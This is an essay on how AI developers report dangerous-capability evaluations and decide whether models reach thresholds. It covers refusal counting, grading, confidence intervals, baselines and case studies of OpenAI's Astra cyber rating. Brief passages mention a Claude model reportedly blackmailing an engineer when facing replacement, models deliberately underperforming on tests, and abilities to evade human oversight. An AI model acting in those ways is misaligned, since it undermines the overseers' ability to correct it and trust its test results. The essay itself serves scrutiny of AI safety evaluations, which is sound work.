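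The answer format can matter even more. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that o3 was no better at this work. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested the two models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

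Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated at around 59%, which would explain why it did not separate the models. This is plausible but not certain, because OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI had not ignored published advice, and it did state which format it used. But few readers would have guessed from the words "single select multiple choice" that an improvement might not show up in that format. Developers who can choose between formats should add a sentence on how their choice could affect the result.

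The report should also explain who wrote the answer key, what qualifications they had, and whether anyone else checked it. If ten of the 100 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will score about 90%, and readers may think it has gaps in its knowledge. On open-ended questions, a rigid marking scheme can also make the score too low by rejecting a correct answer in unfamiliar units. A very loose one gives credit for vague answers that would be useless in a laboratory.

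If people do the grading, the developer should report how many graders there were, how it recruited them, whether they knew which answers came from a model, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements. If another AI model does the grading, the developer should identify it and any changes to it, describe its instructions, and state whether anyone compared its marks with an expert's. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from models in their own family and marked them more favourably. A developer that grades a new model with another of its own models could therefore overstate the new model's ability, and readers can't allow for this unless they know which model did the grading.

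*Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats the comparison with human graders as essential whenever marking is automated. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide also recommends deciding explicitly whether to automate grading, because automation can push evaluators towards questions that a machine can mark and away from the ability they care about. In the invented virus test, a machine could easily check whether the model named the right reagent, but it would be harder to check whether the model's advice would have rescued the experiment.

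STREAM has no criterion on contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data. Contamination usually raises the score on a test of dangerous capabilities, making the model look more capable than it is. Overestimating a model's capability is safer than underestimating it, but it can still cause a false alarm, or hide a real improvement when a contaminated older model is compared with a clean newer one. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 transparency index which found that no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data.

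### Elicitation

The developer must first identify the version of the model it tested. Companies often test a version slightly different from the one they release, and to get full marks under STREAM they must then estimate how the two differ in ability. The developer should also list the safeguards that were active during the test and state whether the testers tried to get around them and, if so, roughly how hard.

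The report then needs to describe the elicitation in detail, including any fine-tuning (extra training) and the number of attempts the model had at each question. "We used custom fine-tuning" is too vague, because readers can't judge the effort without knowing what data the developer used and how. Without these details, they may take a low score as proof that the model lacks an ability, when a criminal with a web search tool could have got much better results from it in a weekend.

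The set-up can greatly affect a model's score. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single techniques, such as training a model to use tools or prompting it to reason step by step, raised test scores enough to rival those of much larger models. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles, without naming the set-up in the same sentence. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous capabilities, but if a developer reported a score from such a test that way, readers could not tell how much of it depended on the tools and software around the model.

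According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, models being compared should always be marked the same way, since otherwise a difference in scores may come from the graders. But the prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model is capable of, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

The network also warns that elicitation can make a score too high. If testers keep adjusting their prompts on the same 100 questions, they may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. It advises evaluators to record each change, why they made it, and how the score moved. A developer could publish a short version of that record. If the last ten of twenty rounds of changes made no difference to the score, that would be fairly good evidence that the testers had elicited most of the capability their method could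 reveal.

### Three ways to count a refusal

Models trained to be safe often refuse to answer questions about weapons, and the developer has to decide how to count these refusals. Suppose the model in the virus example answers 50 of the 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. If the developer leaves out the refused questions, the score is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

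The 50% figure describes what a person gets from this version of the model when asking in this way. It is relevant to casual misuse of the released product, but it cannot show that the model lacks the knowledge, because someone who bypasses the refusals might get more.

The 70% figure assumes that the model could have answered every refused question correctly, so it is useful for ruling an ability out. If the developer has good reason to think that any score under 75% is harmless, the model stays below that threshold even on this worst-case assumption. The figure cannot show that the model has the ability, since 20 of the 70 points come from questions the model never answered. It also accounts only for refusals. Better tools or prompts might turn some of the 30 wrong answers into right ones, so 70% is not an upper limit on what the model could score.

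The 62.5% figure estimates what the model would have scored if it had answered every question, assuming the refused questions are about as hard as the others. Often they won't be, because a model is more likely to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and those could be harder or easier than average.

The choice also affects comparisons between models. Suppose the developer trains the model to refuse more often, and its knowledge stays the same.

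| How refusals count | Before: 50 right, 30 wrong, 20 refused | After: 40 right, 24 wrong, 36 refused |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 50% | 40% |
| As successes | 70% | 76% |
| Left out | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The model's capability had not changed, but its scores fell when refusals counted as failures and rose when they counted as successes. A reader who saw only one set of scores would wrongly conclude that the model had become less or more capable.

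This problem may have affected real results. In the weapons section of the Astra system card, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to calculate what it calls "a conservative upper bound on performance". *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that the few large jumps in Astra's scores probably result from this adjustment. The rule is reasonable for a company trying not to underestimate danger, but readers can't check this explanation from the adjusted scores alone. The number of refusals for each model would largely settle it.

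Someone also has to recognise the refusals. A model may give a harmless partial answer instead of declining outright, and if the developer marks this as wrong, even the "upper bound" will be too low. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from Canada's AI safety institute on the website of the country's industry department (ISED), uses this as an example of a systematic error. An AI model that counts refusals may misclassify them in one direction, which human reviewers can catch by checking a sample.

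The simplest solution is to publish the numbers of right, wrong and refused answers, so that readers can work out all three scores. Testing a helpful-only model as well reduces the problem, because it should refuse few questions. But the helpful-only model does not always score higher. In OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards did better than the one without on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removes refusals can also damage a model's abilities. Both versions' scores are therefore worth reporting.

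### Performance

STREAM requires the summary figures that best represent the result, usually the average and the highest score. The average shows how the model normally performs, and the highest score matters because an attacker can ask repeatedly and keep the best answer. If a report gives only one figure, readers need to know which it is, because an average of 63% over ten runs is much more worrying than a best score of 63% from ten runs.

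The developer should also give the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if evaluators repeated the test with different but similar questions, is 74% to 89%. If another model scores 87%, the same method gives a range of about 79% to 92%. The ranges overlap so much that the scores alone are weak evidence that the second model is better. If both models answered the same questions, a developer could learn more by checking which ones each got right.

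Small differences matter when a score is close to a threshold the developer has set. Suppose the staff in the virus example set an indicative threshold of 50% and the model scores 48%. The confidence interval is about 38% to 58%, so the model could pass on another set of questions. If the report gives only the 48%, readers will think the model fell short. A model that got 17 of 33 questions right would have an even wider interval, from roughly 35% to 67%.

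If a developer asks a model the same 100 questions ten times, it learns how much the answers vary by chance, but little about how the model would do on other questions. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that common ways of reporting test results can mix up different notions of performance and misstate the uncertainty. A developer can avoid some of this confusion by stating whether its uncertainty interval covers repeated runs, other similar questions or both.

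The developer should also report its results after changing conditions that matter for safety, such as removing the model's tools or switching off a safeguard, or explain why it did not try this. If the score rises from 48% to 65% when the model can search the scientific literature, readers can see which kind of access to worry about. Reporting these results also makes it harder for a company to run six versions of a test and publish only the most reassuring result.

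### Baselines

A score of 60% could be alarming or trivial, depending on how well other people or systems score on the same test. For chemical and biological tests, the most useful comparison is usually with human experts. The report should state how many experts took part, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them, and what they scored, with what uncertainty. The word "experts" alone is too vague, since it could mean senior virologists or graduate students in a neighbouring field.

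The conditions matter because people's scores, like a model's, depend on elicitation. Suppose twelve virologists take the 100-question test with no internet access, little time and a flat fee, and average 40%. The model, which scored 50%, then appears to beat the experts. With reference books, ten minutes per question and a bonus for good answers, the same virologists might have averaged 65%, so the first comparison would overstate the danger. Conversely, a developer can make its model look less capable than it is by letting each expert answer only the questions in their own speciality while the model answers all of them.

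Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human baseline, so readers could not see how the model compared with experts. It compared the model with earlier Gemini models on six results and showed that it was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published research, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six results and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They acknowledge that the experts had taken a harder format of one test than the model had, so those scores were not directly comparable.

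A developer may have a good reason not to recruit people for comparison. The law may restrict who can see the questions, for example, or models may already do so much better than people that the comparison is useless. The developer should explain its reason and give readers another reference point, such as a panel of specialists who agree in advance which scores would worry them. For a less capable model, comparison with a stronger one that is already available may be enough. But a developer that only compares its model with the last one may miss the overall trend. Each five-point gain looks modest, so the developer may not notice when a model overtakes the experts.

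### What three reports left out in 2025

Reed and colleagues published their comparison in October 2025. They applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all came out between April and June of that year, before STREAM existed. Two analysts independently judged most of the tests against each criterion, but only one did the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then discussed the results and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They also sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them.

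The main count uses the best score that any test in the three reports achieved on each criterion. By this generous measure, the reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them fully. No report even partly met the other seven, which included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a clear account of what evidence would have overturned the company's conclusion.

Reporting on individual tests was much worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk in the same report. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. Of the three companies, only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, but it left out the human baseline that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave.

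I would not read this as a ranking of the companies' honesty, or their safety, since STREAM measures neither.

 

The study is limited because it covers only three reports, from companies that already disclosed more than most, and because all three researchers had helped write STREAM. They thought reports were becoming more detailed, so the counts may understate how much 2026 reports disclose. Papers from 2026 still cite the first version of the standard.

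### Evaluation Cards and the Canadian guidance

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit, covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, from AI tests of every kind, not just those of dangerous capabilities. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same thing, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was usually no other result to check it against.

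The audit is a by-product of software that Ghosh and colleagues built as an alternative to forms and checklists, which they argue duplicate work and few people fill in. The software gathers information from existing databases, flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, and shows who reported each score and whether scores from different sources are comparable. A card can be useful even when many of its fields are blank. The software also traces each score to a specific part of a test, so someone reading a claim about "MATH", for example, can find the exact set of advanced problems behind it.

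This works well for finding gaps across thousands of results, but software can't recover an explanation that nobody wrote. Whether a virology question resembles the problems a would-be attacker faces is a matter of judgement, and STREAM is better suited to that. (The similarly named proposal by Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, is separate, and offers a format for short summaries of test results.)

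The Canadian guidance is broader and less exact than STREAM. ISED proposes that any evaluator disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The guidance doesn't assign points or set minimum requirements for each item, so two readers could easily disagree about whether a report complies. But it applies to all kinds of tests, and it covers the evaluator's financial and other ties to the developer more directly than STREAM does, which would be useful when a developer pays an outside firm to run a test.

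### What the detail costs

The most serious objection to detailed reporting is that it could help people who want to cause harm. A full set of questions and answers about weapons would serve as a manual, as would a list of successful ways around a model's safeguards. ISED advises evaluators to withhold such material from the public and share it, where appropriate, with governments or the developer. Evaluators can still describe how they built the test and give a made-up example.

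Leaked questions also spoil the test. They can end up in the training data of later models, and developers can use them to generate similar practice questions. ISED therefore argues that evaluators must hold back a large part of a test to reduce this risk substantially. This is a good argument against publishing all 100 questions in the virus example, but a weak one against publishing a single question, because the developer can remove it from future versions with almost no loss to the test.

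Much of this information takes little staff time to report, which matters especially in the days before a release. Testers already know the number of questions, the refusal count and the identity of the grader, and they can calculate a confidence interval in minutes. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. They also provide a template and suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best.

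Human baselines cost more. If twelve virologists each answer 100 questions, at ten minutes per question and $200 an hour, the bill is about $40,000, excluding recruitment. That may be too much for a university group, but it is a small expense for a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Elicitation is harder to disclose, because the details may be commercially valuable or help an attacker. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a sensible rule, although they wrote it for papers at an academic conference. If the developer can publish the evidence, the developer can make its claim at full strength. If it can show the evidence only to independent reviewers, in confidence, it should qualify the claim. If nobody outside the company can see the evidence, the developer may mention the result as background, but should not use it to argue that the model is below a threshold or safe to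 release.

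## Stating whether a model has reached a threshold

People at the company decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because test scores alone don't settle it. Their report has to state the decision precisely enough for an outsider to disagree with it. Developers often state it in a single sentence, such as "the model does not reach our High threshold", which leaves out most of what a reader needs to check the claim now or hold the company to it later.

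### What a complete determination contains

A complete determination gives the threshold in its exact words, the version of the framework it comes from, the version of the model, the date, who decided, the verdict, how confident they are, and the safeguards that follow. All of this fits in a paragraph. The company in the water-supply example could write:

> On 12 February 2027 our safety committee determined that the final version of the model, tested without refusal training, reaches the industrial-attack threshold in version 2.1 of our framework: "the model enables people with ordinary IT training to carry out an attack on industrial machinery that would otherwise need a specialist". We think the model probably reaches this threshold, but we are not certain, mainly because nobody was watching for intruders in our laboratory. Our framework therefore requires us to train the model to refuse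 such requests, run a classifier on every conversation, and check the identity of anyone who gets a less restricted version.

The exact wording matters because thresholds contain many qualifiers that paraphrases tend to omit. If the company had written only that its model "could help attack infrastructure", readers could not tell whether it meant help for beginners or for specialists.

The framework version matters because companies keep revising their thresholds. Google has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates the latest, 3.1, to 17 April 2026. Google gave its verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, before that revision, and on Gemini 4 Argon in October, so anyone comparing the two should first check whether the threshold changed. In the Astra system card, OpenAI refers to "our current Preparedness Framework", which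 will become ambiguous once the company publishes its revision.

A few words are enough to identify the model version. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in its training). Developers should also state what level of access the results reflect. OpenAI noted beside the cyber results it published on 1 September that they show Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which is for defensive security work, and not the default product.

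A statement that a model has reached a threshold needs a date because the conditions the threshold refers to can change while the model stays the same. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that setting clear cyber thresholds is "inherently difficult" because new flaws keep appearing and companies keep patching old ones. A model that can break into a well-protected browser in 2026 may fail against the 2028 version.

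Developers are often vague about who decided and how sure they were. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group and its leadership judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, but it attributes the capability rating only to "we". It also introduces the same cyber rating with "we determined" in one place and "we believe" in another. Readers can't tell whether "believe" signals some doubt or is just more modest wording. "Very likely" or "more likely than not" would be clearer.

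The developer should also name the safeguards that the rating triggers. The decision to release the model is separate and comes later. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company first assesses the inherent risk, then applies safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and only then decides whether to accept it.

### Four ways to word the verdict

Developers use four main forms of words for the verdict, and they differ in what the developer is claiming.

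| Wording | What the developer commits itself to | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| "Reaches" or "meets" | The model has the ability in the threshold, so the matching safeguards are mandatory | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra: Critical in cybersecurity |
| "Does not reach" | The model lacks the ability, even in the hands of someone who elicits it well | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra: High in AI self-improvement |
| "Cannot rule out" | The evidence is too weak to show that the model lacks the ability | Google on Gemini 4 Argon: "approaching" its first cyber threshold |
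| "Treated as" | The company will apply the safeguards whether or not the model has the ability | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5: CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons |

"Reaches" is the clearest of these, but it doesn't tell readers how far past the threshold the model is. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI calling them its most capable released models for cybersecurity and determining that both meet the Critical threshold. GPT-6 Astra already had that rating, and the framework has no higher level, so outsiders can now learn about further growth in OpenAI's cyber capabilities only from the evidence, not from the rating.

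Small qualifiers can also matter. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it is "deploying externally" that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether the company already had a model at that level for its own use.

"Does not reach the threshold" is the hardest conclusion to support, because tests can show that a model has an ability much more easily than that it lacks one. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that its evaluations give only a lower bound, since better prompting, more training or longer runs could bring out more ability. It still concludes that Astra does not reach High in AI self-improvement. One of its tests used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI writes that this is below its indicative threshold but does not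 give the threshold in that passage, so readers can't tell from it how close Astra came.

Less than eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold. The September verdict concerned an earlier model, so this doesn't make it wrong. But a government official who read only "does not reach" would not have known how soon a later model might meet the threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives readers more warning that a model is approaching a critical threshold by including an intermediate "alert threshold". In the excerpt reproduced by ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google reports that the model has reached the alert threshold for cyber ability but "still does not reach" the level required for the critical threshold. Other developers could easily add an intermediate threshold to their own reports.

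A negative verdict can also be too confident. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's November determination that Claude Mythos 5.2 stays below its threshold for automated AI research. He cites METR's estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. In its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had supported its negative verdict partly by reporting that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

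METR's estimate doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, because it was for a different internal model, though one Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in ability. But if the best estimate is 1.9 and the true figure could be 3, a doubling is well within the range, so "cannot rule out" would describe that evidence better than "does not reach".

Some statements sound like a conclusion that a model has not reached a threshold, but claim less. For example, Anthropic writes that it sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. A company that had done almost no testing could truthfully write the same thing. Anthropic did run a full suite of cyber tests, and those tests, rather than the statement, give readers some reason to think the model can't do this.

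"Cannot rule out" is an honest description of weak evidence, but a developer could use it whether the chance that the model has the ability is 5% or 90%. Google hedges further with the word "approaching" in its October report on Argon. In the executive summary quoted by Mowshowitz, Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" capability thresholds for significant help with high-impact cyberattacks, for biological information that could lead to severe harm, and for stealth and situational awareness, meaning the ability to undermine or evade human oversight.

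"Unmitigated" is useful because it shows that Google is describing the model without its safeguards, but "approaching" is much less useful. Read literally, the sentence means that Argon might or might not be near the thresholds. Readers can't tell from it whether Google thinks Argon may already have crossed them, which a determination has to make clear. Google did add safeguards in response, so it acted as though the possibility was serious.

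The Argon report gives conclusions in its chapters as well as in its summary, with separate ones for weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. In a heading on automated research, Google says plainly that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". This is easier to understand and to disprove than the sentence about approaching thresholds.

Google has released further Gemini 4 models since then. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Carbon, which Google designed for software engineering and cybersecurity, scored 88.2% on a test of finding flaws in real software and 54.8% on a test of whether attackers could exploit them. Carbon's safeguards build on Argon's. Neither the scores nor the safeguards establish whether Carbon has reached a threshold. When a developer reuses an earlier model's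 safeguards for a model with stronger cyber skills, it should state whether it also reuses the earlier determination, and why that is still reasonable. The same applies to Neon, a general-purpose model that *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* presents mainly through its results in coding, office work and science.

A company that says it treats a model as having reached a threshold is describing its own conduct. When Anthropic writes that "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities", it promises the corresponding safeguards without claiming that the model could help someone make a known weapon. Outsiders can check whether the company keeps that promise even if they can't check the capability. If the company leaves the safeguards off some conversations, as Anthropic did with its contractors until April 2026, it has not treated the model that way in those conversations.

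### How OpenAI rated Astra in cybersecurity

OpenAI changed its wording from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in less than four weeks, and published its reasons in stages. Under the framework, a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions.

- **The zero-day condition.** With no human intervention, the model can find zero-days of "all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw.
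- **The whole-attack condition.** The model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when somebody gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It mentioned what it called preliminary expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, but published no scores. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the conclusion, but it was suitable for a company that had good reason to worry and hadn't finished testing.

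On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI wrote that it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra "meets" the threshold. It described two benchmarks and two expert-led assessments. The system card of 3 September kept that conclusion and added more tests and important qualifications.

| Evidence | Result | Condition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code | 100% | Zero-day, weakly |
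| Internal version of ExploitBench: 20 recent V8 flaws | Much higher success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, and two zero-days found along the way | Zero-day |
| Sandbox Bench: 22 challenges on software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 solved, against 1 for Sol | Zero-day |
| Expert-led test on a browser | Working break-in using previously unknown flaws | Zero-day, and partly whole-attack |
| Expert-led test on an operating system | Full control from an ordinary user account | Zero-day, and partly whole-attack |
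| FrontierCyber, run by the security company Irregular: 226 challenges | 86 solved, against 34 for Sol | Zero-day |
| CyScenarioBench, also run by Irregular: 10 long attack tasks | 9 solved at least once, against 6 for Sol | Whole-attack |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is probably the least informative number, although it is the most striking. The testers gave Astra a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so the test did not measure whether the model could find unknown flaws. Astra also had five attempts at each flaw and needed only one complete success for full marks, so the score does not show that it would succeed every time.

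OpenAI writes in the card that the results "may be artificially inflated", because Astra may have seen some of these old flaws in training. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a known flaw from the following year and exploited that instead. This is still worrying, because a real attacker would not care which flaw worked, but it is poor evidence that a model can exploit flaws nobody has written about.

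OpenAI built its internal version of the benchmark to deal with this problem. This version uses only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, so Astra could not have memorised them. Astra still did much better than Sol while writing far less text. It also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for, which is closer to what the zero-day condition describes than anything in the original benchmark. But the evidence is narrow, because all 20 flaws are in V8 and the condition requires "many" systems.

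The expert-led assessments are the strongest evidence. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and ordinary research tools, then left it to work with up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They monitored the work for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. This is a good way to test whether the model needs human help, since most security research with AI still depends on a person to direct the model.

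Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version they had given it lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its method to that release, which took another 12 hours. It succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI's post of 1 September mentions neither the missing protections nor the second attempt, and describes the target only as a hardened browser. Astra's success against the official release largely fixes the problem, but the omission is a good reason to wait for the full report before relying on an advance notice.

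The expert tests are also some evidence that Astra meets the whole-attack condition, because it got from a general goal to control of a well-protected machine by itself. But it did not have to choose a target, find a way into an organisation or avoid anyone trying to stop it. CyScenarioBench is closer to that kind of work, and Astra's average success rate on it was 59%, 32 percentage points higher than Sol's. The condition also requires novel strategies, and the card does not establish whether Astra's were novel.

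Irregular's other results are mixed. In FrontierCyber, Astra found zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases, a breadth missing from OpenAI's own tests. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results may not contradict those of OpenAI's experts, who used different targets and gave the model web access, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. But they show how much the verdict depends on the meaning of "hardened". If OpenAI had defined the word next to the verdict, readers could judge whether the browser and the operating system were hardened enough to count.

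OpenAI does not specify in its cybersecurity assessment whether Astra met one condition or both, or which one if only one. In its safety overview, it explains the rating by saying that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This suggests the zero-day condition, which the wording closely follows and for which the evidence is also stronger. But the paraphrase is looser than the threshold, because it omits "all severity levels" and because a model that needs no guidance at each step might still need some human intervention.

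One more sentence would have told readers which condition Astra met. If it meets only the zero-day condition, the most urgent work falls to software makers, who need to find and patch flaws faster. If it can also plan and run whole attacks, organisations that run networks have to prepare for many more attacks. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same rating, but without knowing which condition Astra met, readers can't tell from that rating whether the newer model has met the other one too.

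OpenAI was probably right to give the higher rating. Astra had broken into two widely used and well-protected pieces of software with no expert help, and it would have been reckless to keep the lower rating until it had done so many more times. A strict reader could still argue that "cannot rule out" was the more exact verdict in September, because the evidence does not quite meet either condition. Two expert-led successes are not obviously "many", and OpenAI reports no direct test of "all severity levels".

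### What precautionary ratings protect, and what they hide

A precautionary rating is most useful when a result is close to the threshold. Suppose that nine of the twenty people using the model in the water-supply trial, rather than eleven, had reached the pump controls. That is below the company's indicative threshold of half. But with only twenty people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 66%, so the company can't reasonably conclude that the model is below the threshold or above it. It can still apply the safeguards while it runs a larger trial.

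Anthropic faced a similar choice with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, people who used the model in a test of planning for biological weapons did 2.5 times as well as those without it, just below the threshold for stricter safeguards. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help to require those safeguards, known as ASL-3, so it released the model with them. If the company had treated the threshold as a strict cutoff, it would have released the model with weaker safeguards.

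Too much caution mostly harms ordinary users. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. That harm is real, but a company can relax a safeguard after better tests, whereas nobody can undo a biological attack.

The larger problem is that precautionary ratings can last indefinitely. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer has little reason to pay for a study to determine whether the model has reached the threshold. Sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic still only "treats" Opus 5.5 as having a similar level of ability with known weapons. The public knows that the safeguards apply, but not whether Anthropic thinks the model could help a beginner make a weapon. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on preparing for an attack would want to know that.

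Companies can also blur the difference between a precaution and a firm finding. OpenAI begins its assessment of severe risks in the Astra card by stating that the model "reaches" the High level for biological and chemical capability. In the detailed section, it writes that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that laboratory studies may still change this conclusion. Someone who read only the summary would think OpenAI had established that Astra reaches High, although its own specialists had left that open.

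Developers can keep the protection of a precautionary rating and still tell the public what they think by publishing their best estimate alongside it. A company might write, "We are treating the model as having reached the threshold. We think there is about a one-in-three chance that it has, and we expect results from a larger trial in May." The estimate may turn out to be badly wrong, but readers could compare it with the trial's results, and could ask for those results if they hadn't been published by June.

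## Supporting the determination with evidence

A developer usually has several test results for each threshold and has to reach one verdict from them, even when they conflict. Its report should explain how the results support the verdict, including which results the developer relied on, what each test could have shown, and why results that conflict with the verdict did not change it.

STREAM covers this in its sixth category, which a developer can complete once for a whole set of tests. The developer links its overall conclusion to the evidence, describes the results that would have shown the conclusion to be wrong ("falsification" conditions), and states whether it chose these conditions before testing.

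### Ruling an ability in or out

McCaslin and colleagues include sample text for reporting what a score on an easy test means. The developer in the sample treats a score under 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A higher score only means that the developer has to test further.

A low score on an easy test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than a high score is that it has one, because the test covers things that any dangerous model would know and many harmless models know too. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that its model is as likely as not to have the ability. It expects 98% of models with the ability to score at least 60% on the test, but also expects 60% of models without the ability to do so. A score under 60% then cuts the chance that the model has the ability from 50% to about 5%, while a score of 60% or more raises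 it to only 62%.

A hard test has the opposite pattern. The developer might ask beginners to grow a harmless virus with the model's help, and expect them to succeed with 40% of models that have the ability but only 2% of models that lack it.

| Result | Models with the ability that would get it | Models without it that would get it | Chance that this model has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, under 60% | 2% | 40% | 5% |
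| Easy test, 60% or more | 98% | 60% | 62% |
| Hard trial, beginners fail | 60% | 98% | 38% |
| Hard trial, beginners succeed | 40% | 2% | 95% |

Nobody knows these percentages for a real test, but specialists can often judge whether a dangerous model would be likely to fail it. That is enough to decide roughly how much evidence a failure provides. A developer that wants to conclude "does not reach" should show that its model fails a test that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass. This argument would be weaker if the model deliberately underperformed, because a low score would no longer reliably indicate what the model can do.

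The threat model also affects what a result can rule out. To use a virus as a weapon, an attacker has to choose it, obtain it, grow it and spread it. If the attacker can't grow the virus without help, and the model can't help with that stage, high scores on the other stages matter much less. To show that the model poses a danger, the developer has to show that it helps with every stage the attacker couldn't otherwise manage. If a report lists scores without matching them to stages, readers can't make either argument.

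### Choosing the scores in advance

Developers should decide what each score would mean before they see any results. Staff who already know that the model scored 62% can easily, and perhaps sincerely, find reasons why 65% was the right threshold. Social scientists guard against the same temptation through preregistration, recording their predictions and methods before collecting data. McCaslin and colleagues cite this as a precedent. A company that doesn't want to publish its plan early could give a dated copy to an auditor or a government institute and say so in the report.

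Two cutoff scores are usually better than one. For the hypothetical 100-question virus test, the staff could treat a score under 40% as evidence against the ability and a score over 70% as strong evidence for it, and run a laboratory trial if the score falls in between. With a single cutoff at 50%, the verdict would depend partly on luck because the test is so short.

The plan also has to fix the scoring method. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that it changed how it scores ExploitBench, the test on known browser flaws, after the GPT-5.6 Sol card, and that the change raised scores slightly overall. If the threshold was set under the old scoring, a model scored the new way could cross it without being more capable. Rescoring the older model with the new method would avoid this.

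If a developer has a good reason to change the plan after seeing results, such as a broken question or a misconfigured run, it should report the original rule, the new rule and the verdict under each. Readers have little reason to worry about the change if both verdicts are the same.

### When results disagree

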